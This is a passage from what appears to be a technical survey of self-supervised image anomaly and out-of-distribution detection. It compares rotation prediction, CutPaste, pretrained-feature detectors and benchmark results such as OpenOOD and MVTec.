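The predictor depended even more on the choice of transformation. When trained to recognise CutOut, it was no better than chance at detecting other CIFAR-10 classes, presumably because a black patch, like blur, is easy to recognise whatever the picture shows. With the geometric set, it reached an AUROC of 86.3%, the best result on other classes of any detector compared. Golan and El-Yaniv reported 86.0%. The two figures are comparable because, when classes are of equal size, the one-versus-rest AUROC is the average of the nine pairwise AUROCs.

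Matching does not explain all of the geometric predictor's results. The predictor detected inverted colours with an AUROC of 88.1%, although none of the geometric transformations changes any colours. It also came within four points of the matched predictor on missing patches. These results better fit Golan and El-Yaniv's account, in which an anomaly only has to make the prediction harder, whether or not it looks like a transformed normal image.

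Yoo and colleagues do not report results for a predictor trained on rotation alone. The predictor has no baseline, so their evidence that a bad transformation can be worse than none comes only from the other two detectors.

### Other classes as anomalies

Across the 360 tasks with real classes, rotation helped both the autoencoder and DeepSAD more than any other transformation, followed by the vertical flip. With DeepSAD on MNIST, rotation was the only one of the 13 transformations that significantly improved on Deep SVDD, but on Fashion-MNIST it had no clear effect and vertical flips hurt performance.

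Rotation can also improve average performance while making some anomalies harder to detect. With CIFAR-10's planes as the normal class, rotation improved DeepSAD overall, and birds, frogs and deer became easier to detect. But cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily, became harder. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the backgrounds. Cars and trucks stand on the ground, so they are easy to separate from planes even without rotation. A rotated plane still has sky around it, so training with rotated planes teaches the detector to reject other things in the sky, such as birds. This explanation seems less convincing for frogs and deer, which rarely appear against the sky. The autoencoder showed a weaker form of the same bias.

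Yoo and colleagues attribute rotation's success on these tasks to a good match with the anomalies, but the match is hard to establish here because no known function turns images of one class, such as planes, into images of another, such as frogs. They tried to measure the match with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of images, computed on features from a pretrained network. Averaged over the four datasets, rotated normal images were closer to the anomalies than normal images altered in any other way. On CIFAR-10, however, the dataset on which rotation-based detectors became known, rotation brought the normal images no closer to the other classes, with a distance of 0.267 for rotated images and 0.265 for unaltered ones. Without an independent measure of the match, it is circular to say that rotation works on CIFAR-10 because it matches the anomalies.

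### CutPaste and industrial defects

Factory inspection is a practical case in which rotation is a poor choice. The anomaly is usually a scratch, crack or stain on a product that otherwise looks normal and stands the same way up as all the others. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, designed a transformation for this case:

1. Cut a small rectangle of random size and shape out of a normal training image.
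2. Optionally, rotate the piece or change its colours slightly.
3. Paste it back into the same image at a random position.

A network g then learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones. If CP(x) is the altered version of image x and CE is the ordinary classification loss, the training loss is the average over normal images of

$$\text{CE}\big(g(x),0\big)+\text{CE}\big(g(\text{CP}(x)),1\big)$$

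After training, Li and colleagues discard the classifier's output and fit a single Gaussian to the features of the normal images. The anomaly score is in effect the Mahalanobis distance that SSD uses.

They tested the method on MVTec, which has ten kinds of object and five textures, each with 60 to 391 training images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch. The three-way version in the last column also uses long, thin patches that resemble scratches, and the network classifies each image as containing an ordinary patch, a thin one or neither.

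| Product | Rotation | CutPaste | CutPaste, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 29.7% | 67.9% | 93.1% |
| Grid | 60.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Screw | 35.8% | 54.4% | 86.3% |
| Capsule | 71.8% | 87.9% | 96.2% |
| Cable | 85.3% | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| Wood | 95.8% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Toothbrush | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Li and colleagues attribute some of rotation's failures to objects photographed at different angles, such as screws. Rotation also did badly on capsules, even though they are aligned. A crack, like the glasses in the CelebA test, doesn't change which way up the object is. Rotation did well on wood, perhaps because the grain has a direction.

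Rotation may be able to do better than the 73.1%, but even the 83.5% that Sohn and colleagues got from rotation features is well below CutPaste's result.

On CIFAR-10 the order reverses. In the one-versus-rest test, rotation scores 91.3% and CutPaste 69.4%.

The content of the patch matters. When Li and colleagues filled it with plain grey, as in standard CutOut, the average on MVTec was only 71.3%, and random colours gave 76.1%. A uniform patch is easy to detect, so the network can succeed without learning much about the product. A piece of the same image has the right colours and texture, so the network has to detect the break in the pattern.

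CutPaste images don't imitate defects very realistically. Li and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions and found that the pasted images hardly overlapped with the real defects, yet the network separated both from normal images. It also detected artificial defects in shapes and colours absent from its training data, such as hearts and digits, with an average AUROC of 98.3%. So a transformation may only need to match the anomaly broadly, by damaging a small part of the image when the real anomalies do the same.

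Developers of inspection systems may not need an auxiliary task. Features from a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.5% on MVTec without further training, almost as good as three-way CutPaste trained from scratch. Training that network further with CutPaste raised the figure to 96.6%.

### Choosing the transformation without labels

Even within the right family of transformations, the settings can matter a lot. In *DSV*, Yoo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on the MVTec carpets with CutOut patches of different sizes, and AUROC ranged from 24.2% to 81.5%. Their method, DSV, selects a detector without using labels. It trains one for each of 17 patch sizes, then compares the features of the transformed training images with those of the unlabelled test images, some of which are anomalous. It selects the detector whose transformed images seem to lie closest to the anomalies.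 On 21 inspection tasks with CutPaste, DSV's choices averaged 88.4%, compared with 78.8% for the average setting.

Training 17 detectors to keep one is wasteful. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, propose ST-SSAD, which adjusts the transformation during training. It alternates between two steps. The first trains the detector to separate normal images from transformed ones, as CutPaste does. The second changes the transformation's settings slightly to reduce a validation loss, computed on unlabelled images that include anomalies. Averaged over the n validation images, the loss is

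$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert z_i-\mu_{\text{train}}\rVert+\lVert z_i-\mu_{\text{transformed}}\rVert\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of validation image i, and the two μ's are the average features of the normal training images and of their transformed copies. ST-SSAD first rescales all the features to a fixed overall spread so the network can't reduce the loss just by shrinking them.

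For example, suppose the normal images all lie at (0, 0) in feature space and their transformed copies at (10, 0). The validation set has one normal image at (0, 0) and one anomaly. If the anomaly also lies at (10, 0), the loss after rescaling is 1. If it lies at (0, 10), the loss is 1.39, and the method would keep adjusting the transformation.

These small adjustments require a transformation whose output changes smoothly with its settings. Cutting and pasting does not meet this requirement, so ST-SSAD uses CutDiff, a dark, soft-edged patch whose size, shape and angle it can learn. For house numbers, it learns an angle of rotation instead. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly, it learned an angle of 180 degrees and reached an AUROC of 94.4%.

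The tests covered 18 pairs of digits and 23 types of industrial defect. On the digits, ST-SSAD averaged 80.6%, against 71.4% for a detector that picks a new random angle in every pass through the data. Its advantage was smaller on the defects, where its AUROC averaged 72.2%, against 68.4% for CutDiff with random settings. ST-SSAD had the best AUROC on nine of the 23 types, but it beat random CutDiff on only 13, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On carpets contaminated with metal its AUROC was 7.6%, so it nearly always ranked contaminated carpets as more normal than intact ones.

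Some of these failures occur because CutDiff can't imitate the defect. It can only darken an image, while oil stains on the tiles are lighter than their surroundings, and no setting of its patch looks like a long, thin thread. The researchers still had to choose the family of transformation themselves, using CutDiff for defects and rotation for digits. Both DSV and ST-SSAD also need unlabelled images that already contain the anomalies. A factory with a backlog of unsorted photographs could plausibly have such images, but not for a kind of defect that has never occurred.

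The same problem exists outside image detection. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, examined ten self-supervised methods for finding unusual nodes in a network, such as fraudulent accounts. They found that published results often relied on settings chosen using the labels, a mistake known as label leakage. In one method, the weighting of the two losses was tuned for each dataset using its labels. The gap between the best and worst settings averaged 7.3% of the best AUROC for the most stable method and 30.0% for the least stable.

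Their remedy, AutoGAD, picks the setting that most clearly separates the scores of the k most anomalous nodes from the rest. It beat the median setting on average for eight of the ten methods, by up to 5.6%, and fell short of the best setting by 1.7% to 14.1%. Choosing k requires a rough idea of how many anomalies there are. A detector can also separate the scores clearly but flag the wrong nodes.

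### Whether rotation was cherry-picked

Using rotation for photographs of objects mostly reflects justified prior knowledge, though the charge is partly right. Golan and El-Yaniv's decision to drop blurring and sharpening must have relied on tests with anomalies. But the argument for rotation came from Gidaris and colleagues, who proposed it for learning features, not for detecting anomalies. In the 360 tasks with real classes, rotation also came first with two detectors that work quite differently from Golan and El-Yaniv's. A choice merely tuned to one method's test scores would probably not have transferred so well.

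Using rotation still assumes that normal images have a usual orientation and that anomalies will be different objects, not small defects in the same object. The first assumption can be checked without any anomalies, as CSI's experiment with textures showed. Normal images can't confirm the second, but users often know whether it holds from the purpose of the system. A screw factory, for example, is looking for damaged screws, so a method's ability to tell horses from frogs is not a reason to use it there.

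The cherry-picking criticism is stronger against settings tuned separately for each dataset, such as patch sizes or loss weights, because general knowledge about photographs gives little reason to prefer one value over another. It also applies to any claim that high scores on CIFAR-10 make rotation a good general-purpose anomaly detector. Even with suitable images, the example of the planes suggests also using a detector trained without rotation, to catch anomalies that rotation makes harder to detect.

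## ImageNet-scale benchmarks and large pretrained models

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods under the same rules, which makes it harder to tune a method on its own test images. The benchmark covers labelled multi-class detection on datasets from CIFAR-10 up to ImageNet-1K. Rotation prediction was among the best methods on CIFAR-10. On the larger datasets, it still helped with far out-of-distribution images but did little or nothing for near ones. On the older one-class tests, detectors that start from a large pretrained network had already outperformed it.

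### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, usually for 100 epochs. They averaged each method's results over three runs. For ImageNet-1K, they used a ResNet-50 and a single run. They tuned any adjustable settings in a score on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. They excluded the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images with visible artefacts.

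Both ImageNet benchmarks use the same OOD images. The near group consists of SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is drawn from a general photo collection.

In this benchmark, "RotPred" is Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier, which is trained on class labels and has a rotation head. Its score uses both heads. The table compares its AUROC with those of an ordinary classifier scored by MSP, the best method that uses no outliers, and outlier exposure.

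| Training data | OOD group | MSP | RotPred | Best without outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.7% | 92.7% (RotPred) | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 76.4% | 81.1% (maximum logit) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 88.4% | 88.4% (RotPred) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 81.6% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 84.8% |
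| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 92.6% | 94.5% (NPOS) | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0% | 76.5% | 78.2% (ASH) | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2% | 90.0% | 95.7% (ASH) | – |

LogitNorm rescales the logit vector to a fixed length in training and testing, and NPOS trains with artificial outliers generated in feature space. The other three methods change only how a trained classifier computes its score. Maximum logit uses the highest logit instead of the highest probability, temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

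### Better on far images, no better on near ones

RotPred had a higher far AUROC than MSP on all four benchmarks, by 5.9 points on average. Its near AUROC was almost five points higher on CIFAR-10 and half a point higher on ImageNet-1K but lower on the other two, so the average difference was close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in 2019, when their largest gains were on textures and house numbers.

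The 3.8-point drop on near images for CIFAR-100 is far larger than the variation between runs. The rotation term in the score is a likely cause. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with rotation loss alone, it detected CIFAR-10 images no better than chance. Adding such a term to a fairly good confidence score mostly adds noise. The same term helps with far images such as textures and digits, because they have either no upright position or one that the network never learned. Zhang and colleagues did not score the jointly trained network without its rotation head, so this explanation remains an inference.

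Outlier exposure beat RotPred on near images in all three benchmarks that tested both, but did worse on far images in each. Its 88.3% on CIFAR-100 should be treated with some caution, because Zhang and colleagues took the training outliers from ImageNet categories, and one of the two near test sets is Tiny ImageNet. The outliers and the Tiny ImageNet images are similar in style, though they share no categories.

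Rotation training hardly changed classification accuracy. It rose from 95.1% to 95.4% on CIFAR-10, which is within the variation between runs, and fell from 77.3% to 76.0% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200 it stayed at 86.4%, and on ImageNet-1K it went from 76.2% to 76.6% in the single run.

### ImageNet-1K, and the methods nobody ran on it

On ImageNet-1K, five methods that only change how an already trained classifier is used to score images beat RotPred on near out-of-distribution images, and seven beat it on far ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods excel on small datasets and rescoring methods on large ones. They suggest the more complicated training may need larger networks or more time.

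These results may understate RotPred's performance. For training methods without published ImageNet weights, Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already been trained in the ordinary way and trained it for 30 more epochs at a low learning rate. This probably includes RotPred, since Hendrycks and colleagues had trained only one-class detectors on ImageNet photographs. If so, the network learned its features almost entirely without the rotation task. RotPred still had the best near AUROC of the training methods, but by only 0.2 points.

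ASH is the best scoring rule on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 its near AUROC is 75.3%, almost 13 points below that of MSP, so CIFAR results would not have led anyone to choose it for ImageNet. Ordinary data augmentation also improved detection on ImageNet-1K. Training with AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, raised the near AUROC of MSP to 77.5%, a point above RotPred, and that of ASH to 82.2%, the highest in the comparison.

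OpenOOD has no ImageNet results for CSI because training it there was beyond the group's computing resources, two graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. CSI's usual schedule uses eight copies of every image and 1,000 passes, which for ImageNet-1K comes to about ten billion image copies, each with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. The missing results therefore reflect CSI's computing requirements and are not evidence of how well it would detect anomalies.

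On the small datasets, CSI did worse than RotPred. Its near and far AUROCs were 89.5% and 92.0% on CIFAR-10, and 71.5% and 66.3% on CIFAR-100, where its classification accuracy was only 61.6%. These figures may understate the labelled version of CSI, because the benchmark may have used unlabelled training. CSI's CIFAR-10 accuracy of 91.2% is close to the 90.2% that Tack and colleagues got from a linear classifier on features learned without labels, and its near AUROC on CIFAR-10 is also similar to their unlabelled result.

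OpenOOD does not include SSD, although Sehwag and colleagues had trained it on ImageNet and reported the doubtful ImageNet-O result. It does include a closely related score, the Mahalanobis distance on the features of an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet-1K this reached 55.4% on near images and 74.3% on far ones, well below MSP. CIDER, which like SSD+ pulls together the features of each class, reached 69.0% and 92.2%. These results give little reason to expect SSD to do well on near images at this scale, though neither is a test of SSD.

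Zhang and colleagues measured scoring time on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs and list RotPred and ASH among the methods that can increase it by orders of magnitude. Passing four rotated copies through the network should only multiply the time by about four, so RotPred's result may partly reflect the implementation.

A further test on ImageNet-1K adds blurred photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes, all labeled as familiar. The near AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than a tenth of theirs. This supports Ahmed and Courville's complaint that detectors react to image changes unrelated to the object.

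### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet features

While some groups designed better auxiliary tasks, others asked whether a detector needed to learn its features from the normal images. The simplest detector in *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) uses features from a large ResNet trained to classify ImageNet images, with no further training. It scores an image by its average distance to the nearest normal training images in feature space.

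They compared it with the three-headed rotation-and-shift detector of Hendrycks and colleagues. The last column shows the result after further training on the normal images.

| Normal images | Rotation and shifts | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features | Adapted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 80.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
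| Cats versus dogs | 86.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Objects in aerial photographs | 73.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Bird species | 64.4% | 95.3% | – |
| White blood cells | 57.7% | 87.4% | – |

The gap is widest on datasets with few training images, such as the bird species with about 30 each, and on those whose objects have no upright position, such as blood cells and aerial photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 upright images per class, the unadapted features led the rotation detector by only 2.4 points.

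To adapt the features, Reiss and colleagues continued training the last two blocks of the network with the Deep SVDD loss, which again risks collapse. One of their remedies is to stop early. Another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for classifying ImageNet:

$$\sum_{x}\lVert \psi(x)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here ψ is the network, c is the centre of the normal images, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i^*$ are the values of weight i before and after adaptation, and $F_i$ is large when a small change in that weight would strongly affect the ImageNet loss. The penalty therefore does little to restrict weights that barely affect that loss.

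The comparison is deliberately uneven, since one detector was trained on 5,000 images and the other on more than a million, most of them labelled by people. Reiss and colleagues reply that the pretrained weights are free to download and work on very different kinds of image, so how well a detector can do without them is "mostly of pure academic interest". That is hard to dispute for photographs, but they acknowledge that other kinds of data did not yet have such general-purpose networks.

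### Rotation prediction gets worse with better features

The rotation task did not benefit from pretrained weights. When Reiss and colleagues started the rotation-and-shift detector from an ImageNet network, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) reports a similar drop for CSI, from 94.3% to 89.5%.

The accuracy of the rotation predictions explains the loss. Starting from random weights, the network predicted the correct rotation for 94.0% of normal images and 51.6% of anomalies. With pretrained weights, the figures were 92.3% and 61.3%. The detector depends on the gap between the two groups, which shrank from 42 to 31 percentage points.

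Reiss and colleagues illustrate this with deer as the normal class and horses as the anomaly. A network trained only on deer may rely on the antlers to predict an image's rotation, so it will make mistakes on horses. A pretrained network can also use the sky, which works for both animals, so it predicts rotation better but detects anomalies worse. GOAD's result in Kim and colleagues' comparison shows that transformation prediction can still work on top of a pretrained network if the transformations are applied to its features instead of the image.

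Larger networks did not help CSI either. Reiss and Hoshen tested it on one-class CIFAR-10 using networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers and got 94.3% each time. They attribute this to the small number of normal images. With only 200 training images per class, CSI fell to 81.3%, while their own pretrained detector reached 96.5%.

### A contrastive loss measured from the centre

Reiss and Hoshen found that contrastive training ruined pretrained features within a few passes over the data, although they had expected it to adapt the features better than the Deep SVDD loss does. An ImageNet network produces fairly similar features for all photographs of aeroplanes, so these features lie in a small region of the sphere. The quickest way to lower the contrastive loss is to spread them over the whole sphere. Sohn and colleagues had described the same conflict between contrastive loss and compact features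 in networks trained from scratch.

The remedy is to measure angles from the centre of the normal images instead of the origin. Let $z_i$ be the features of copy i, scaled to length 1, and let c be the average of such features over the training set before adaptation. For two copies i and j of the same image, the mean-shifted loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i-c,\;z_j-c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i-c,\;z_k-c)/\tau)}$$

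Suppose two aeroplane images have features 10 degrees above and below the horizontal axis, at (0.985, 0.174) and (0.985, −0.174). Their cosine similarity is 0.94, so the ordinary loss pushes them apart strongly. Subtracting the centre, (0.985, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. This is the lowest possible similarity, so training can focus on matching copies of the same image.

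This detector reached 97.2% on one-class CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-152 and 98.6% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Part of the improvement over CSI comes from network size. With a ResNet-18, which CSI also used, the detector scored 94.8%, only half a point above CSI. Its advantage was larger on the CIFAR-100 superclasses (94.4% against 89.6%) and on cats versus dogs (98.4% against 86.3%).

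The lead of pretrained features also depends on having a single normal class. Reiss and Hoshen repeated the test with nine unlabelled CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, a setting closer to most practical uses than the one-class test. The older self-supervised detectors did quite well here. The rotation detector scored 76.7% and CSI 79.0%, slightly above the 76.2% for nearest neighbours on the raw ImageNet features. Scaling the features to length 1 raised the nearest-neighbour score to 80.4%, and the mean-shifted loss reached 85.3%.

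*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) replaced the contrastive auxiliary task with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The paper reports the best results of its time in one-class, multi-class and near-OOD detection. It attributes them to reconstruction, which it says helps a network learn the actual distribution of the familiar images.

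### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

SSD scored 69.6% and SSD+ 78.3% on the hardest of the usual CIFAR tests, which uses CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put the best earlier result at about 85% and raised it to 96% without a new detection method. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K using labeled CIFAR-100 images, then scored test images by MSP or by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

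| Pretrained network | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet, 101 layers and wider | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer with a ResNet in front | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer, further training cut short | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 88.8% | 81.3% |

Comparing the last two rows gives a rough estimate of how much the pretraining labels help. Both networks classify CIFAR-100 with nearly the same accuracy, about 89%, but the one pretrained with labels detects CIFAR-10 images 4.3 points better. The network pretrained without labels still beat the earlier record.

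The type of network mattered as much as the data, since the 50-layer ResNet was trained on the same collection and stayed below 82%. But transformers are not better detectors in general. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers trained only on that dataset had no clear advantage over a ResNet, although they were about five points more accurate as classifiers. Apparently transformers need either the larger pretraining collection or scoring rules that suit them better to outperform ResNets at detection.

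Fort and colleagues also took the test themselves, sorting CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and scored about 96%. This rough estimate of human performance suggests that most of the best network's remaining errors are on images that people also find ambiguous.

Adding a few known outliers removed most of those errors. The AUROC rose to 98.7% with one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and to 99.5% with ten per class. As in SSDk, these outliers come from the same classes as the test anomalies, so the result applies to types of anomaly that the user has already seen.

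### When the pretraining data contain the "unknown" classes

The same objection applies to all these results. A detector is supposed to flag kinds of objects that were absent from its training data, but a network pretrained on ImageNet has been trained on thousands of labelled aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. ImageNet overlaps heavily with the usual test datasets. When Zhang and colleagues collected outliers for CIFAR from 800 ImageNet categories, they discarded 203 because they were related to CIFAR classes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term PT-OOD for images that resemble the pretraining data but belong to none of the classes that the detector should accept.

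Overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark classes helps if pretraining has already separated horses from deer in feature space, but it could hurt if the network scores an image as normal because it was trained on many similar ones, as happened with the rotation task.

Fort and colleagues showed that knowing the names of the anomalous classes can improve detection. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, which can compare a picture with any piece of text. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it detected CIFAR-10 images as anomalies with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised this to 94.7%. The detector used no training images from either dataset, and the added names let it use what CLIP had already learned about the anomalous classes.

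Overlap does not explain everything, since the 50-layer ResNet that Fort and colleagues tested did worse than the transformer despite the same overlap. ImageNet-1K also has no classes for types of white blood cell, yet its features separated them with an AUROC of 87.4%. The fairest baseline for that result is the one-class SVM, at 75.4%, because rotation prediction could not work on cells. On the other hand, the advantage over the rotation detector was 31 points on birds, of which ImageNet has many species, but just over one point on greyscale pictures of clothes. The amount of data per class also differs, so these figures cannot separate its effect from that of overlap.

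Pretraining data also overlaps with the newer benchmarks. SSB-hard draws its 980 unfamiliar categories from ImageNet-21K, which Fort and colleagues used to pretrain their networks. For a detector built on such a network, the near test would include classes the network had already been trained on with labels. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by using networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. For models such as CLIP, it is hard to find any ordinary object that was certainly absent from the training data.

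How serious this is depends on the use. Someone who wants a classifier of 100 products to reject everything else benefits from a network already trained on many other kinds of objects. But a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a pretrained detector would notice a kind of object absent from its pretraining data. The benchmark is a fairer test of that ability for detectors trained from scratch.

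### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

*Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* reported an AUROC of 99.3% on one-class CIFAR-10 in 2025. At that level, a detector wrongly ranks fewer than one in a hundred pairs of normal and anomalous images, so differences between new methods on this test no longer mean much. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K left far more room for improvement, with a best AUROC of 82.2% in Zhang and colleagues' October 2024 results.

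Many recent detectors leave the pretrained network frozen and put a simple statistical model on top. A common choice is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large image collection. Zhang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on its features and compared it with a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K with labels. DINOv2 was better in every detection test and more accurate as a classifier. CLIP, used without further training, was clearly better on far images but had mixed results on near ones. Detectors built on DINOv2 still rely on self-supervised learning, but it happens once, on a huge general collection, instead of separately on each set of normal images.

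For industrial inspection, Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, reduced the rest of the system to a textbook method. DINOv2 turns each small patch of a normal image into a feature vector x. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these vectors vary, and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. With μ as the average vector and the kept directions as the columns of C, the anomaly score of a patch is the squared length of whatever those directions cannot account for:

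$$S(x)=\big\lVert (x-\mu)-CC^{\top}(x-\mu)\big\rVert^2$$

For example, if normal patches vary only in their first feature, a new patch that differs from the average by 4 in the first feature and by 1 in the second scores 1, because variation in the first feature is normal. An image's score is the average score of its most anomalous 1% of patches. Mai and colleagues had earlier found that the directions in which normal data barely vary are also useful for tabular data.

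With a single normal image per product, SubspaceAD reached an AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec and 93.2% on VisA, a newer and more varied set of industrial products. Three-way CutPaste, trained from scratch on at least 60 images per product, had reached 95.2% on MVTec. However, SubspaceAD uses a very large network, which takes about 0.3 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card.

SubspaceAD rotates images for the opposite reason to CSI. It adds 30 randomly rotated copies of the normal image to the normal data, so that a screw lying at a different angle does not count as a defect. In their main tests, Lendering and colleagues skipped the rotations only for transistors, whose orientation matters.

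Rotation prediction returned in 2026 as a way to train language models that also process images, though not for anomaly detection. *V-GIFT* (2026) adds questions about an image's rotation to the training data to make models rely more on the image. *Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a model to predict the rotation of each test image before the model answers a question about that image.

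## Why the auxiliary tasks help: the explanations compared

Researchers have offered five explanations for these gains. Predicting rotations may force a network to learn shape when it could otherwise rely on texture. The network may fail the task on unfamiliar objects, so its errors reveal them. The altered images may stand in for real outliers, or the task may preserve features that an ordinary classifier would discard. Part of the gain may also come from averaging the score over many copies of each test image. Several experiments test these ideas directly, although some measure something other than anomaly detection.

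### Shape instead of texture

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the shape explanation with a picture of a zebra. A classifier can recognise a zebra by its stripes, but stripes look much the same upside down. To tell which way up the zebra is, a network has to use the animal's shape.

If this is right, rotation training should help when image damage removes fine texture but leaves the outlines. The evidence from the corrupted CIFAR-10 images is mixed. Joint training raised accuracy by 11.6 points on images with Gaussian noise and 11.4 points on those with glass blur, compared with 4.6 points on average. But it also raised accuracy by 8.9 points on images with altered contrast, which affects both outlines and texture.

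In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested the idea more directly. They used 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. They trained networks on ImageNet with several tasks, froze the layers that compute the features, and retrained the remaining layers to name objects. Then they counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often the texture.

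| Training task | Network | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | AlexNet | 17.5% | 41.2% |
| Predicting rotations | AlexNet | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Naming objects | ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Predicting rotations | ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Naming objects, with SimCLR's image alterations | ResNet-50 | 23.1% | 34.0% |

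Predicting rotations made both networks rely much less on texture. Hermann and colleagues suggest this is because a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with the task. But the ResNet-50 hardly got better at using shape, and on more than half of the images its answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. This is partly because it classified images poorly in general. It named only 44.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 75.8% for the network trained with labels.

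The effect depends on predicting the rotation. When Hermann and colleagues only added rotated images to an ordinary classifier's training data, its preference for shape over texture stayed the same. An ordinary classifier's features also contain more information about shape than its answers suggest. A simple classifier trained on features from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 identified the shape correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

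Reliance on shape is a less convincing explanation for why contrastive detectors work. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, an ordinary classifier trained with SimCLR's alterations followed the shape more often than SimCLR did, so the alterations seem to matter more than the contrastive task. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that SimCLR networks followed the texture in 58% to 61% of their decisions on such images, about as often as Inception-V3, a classifier trained with labels. Random cropping made classifiers rely more on texture, yet SimCLR detects almost no anomalies without it.

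Rotation prediction is also not the best task on every dataset. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared six auxiliary tasks for one-class detection. Rotation prediction had the highest average AUROC on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to the task's use of high-level object features. On Fashion-MNIST, solving jigsaw puzzles worked better. A network also has to learn how the parts of a coat fit together to reassemble a shuffled picture of one, so this result is compatible with the shape explanation but gives rotation no special role in it.

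### Errors on unfamiliar objects

For detectors that score rotation errors, what matters is the difference between the network's accuracy on normal images and its accuracy on anomalies. Suppose a detector shows the network one rotated copy of each image and flags the image if the network gets the rotation wrong. If the network is right for a share a of normal images and a share b of anomalies, and ties count as half, then

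$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Reiss and colleagues' network correctly predicted the rotation and shift for 94.0% of normal images and 51.6% of anomalies. Scoring each image only by whether that prediction was correct would give an AUROC of 71.2%. When the network started from pretrained weights, the accuracies were 92.3% and 61.3%, which would give an AUROC of 65.5%. Their actual detectors did much better because they combine probabilities from many copies of each image, but they also got worse with pretrained weights.

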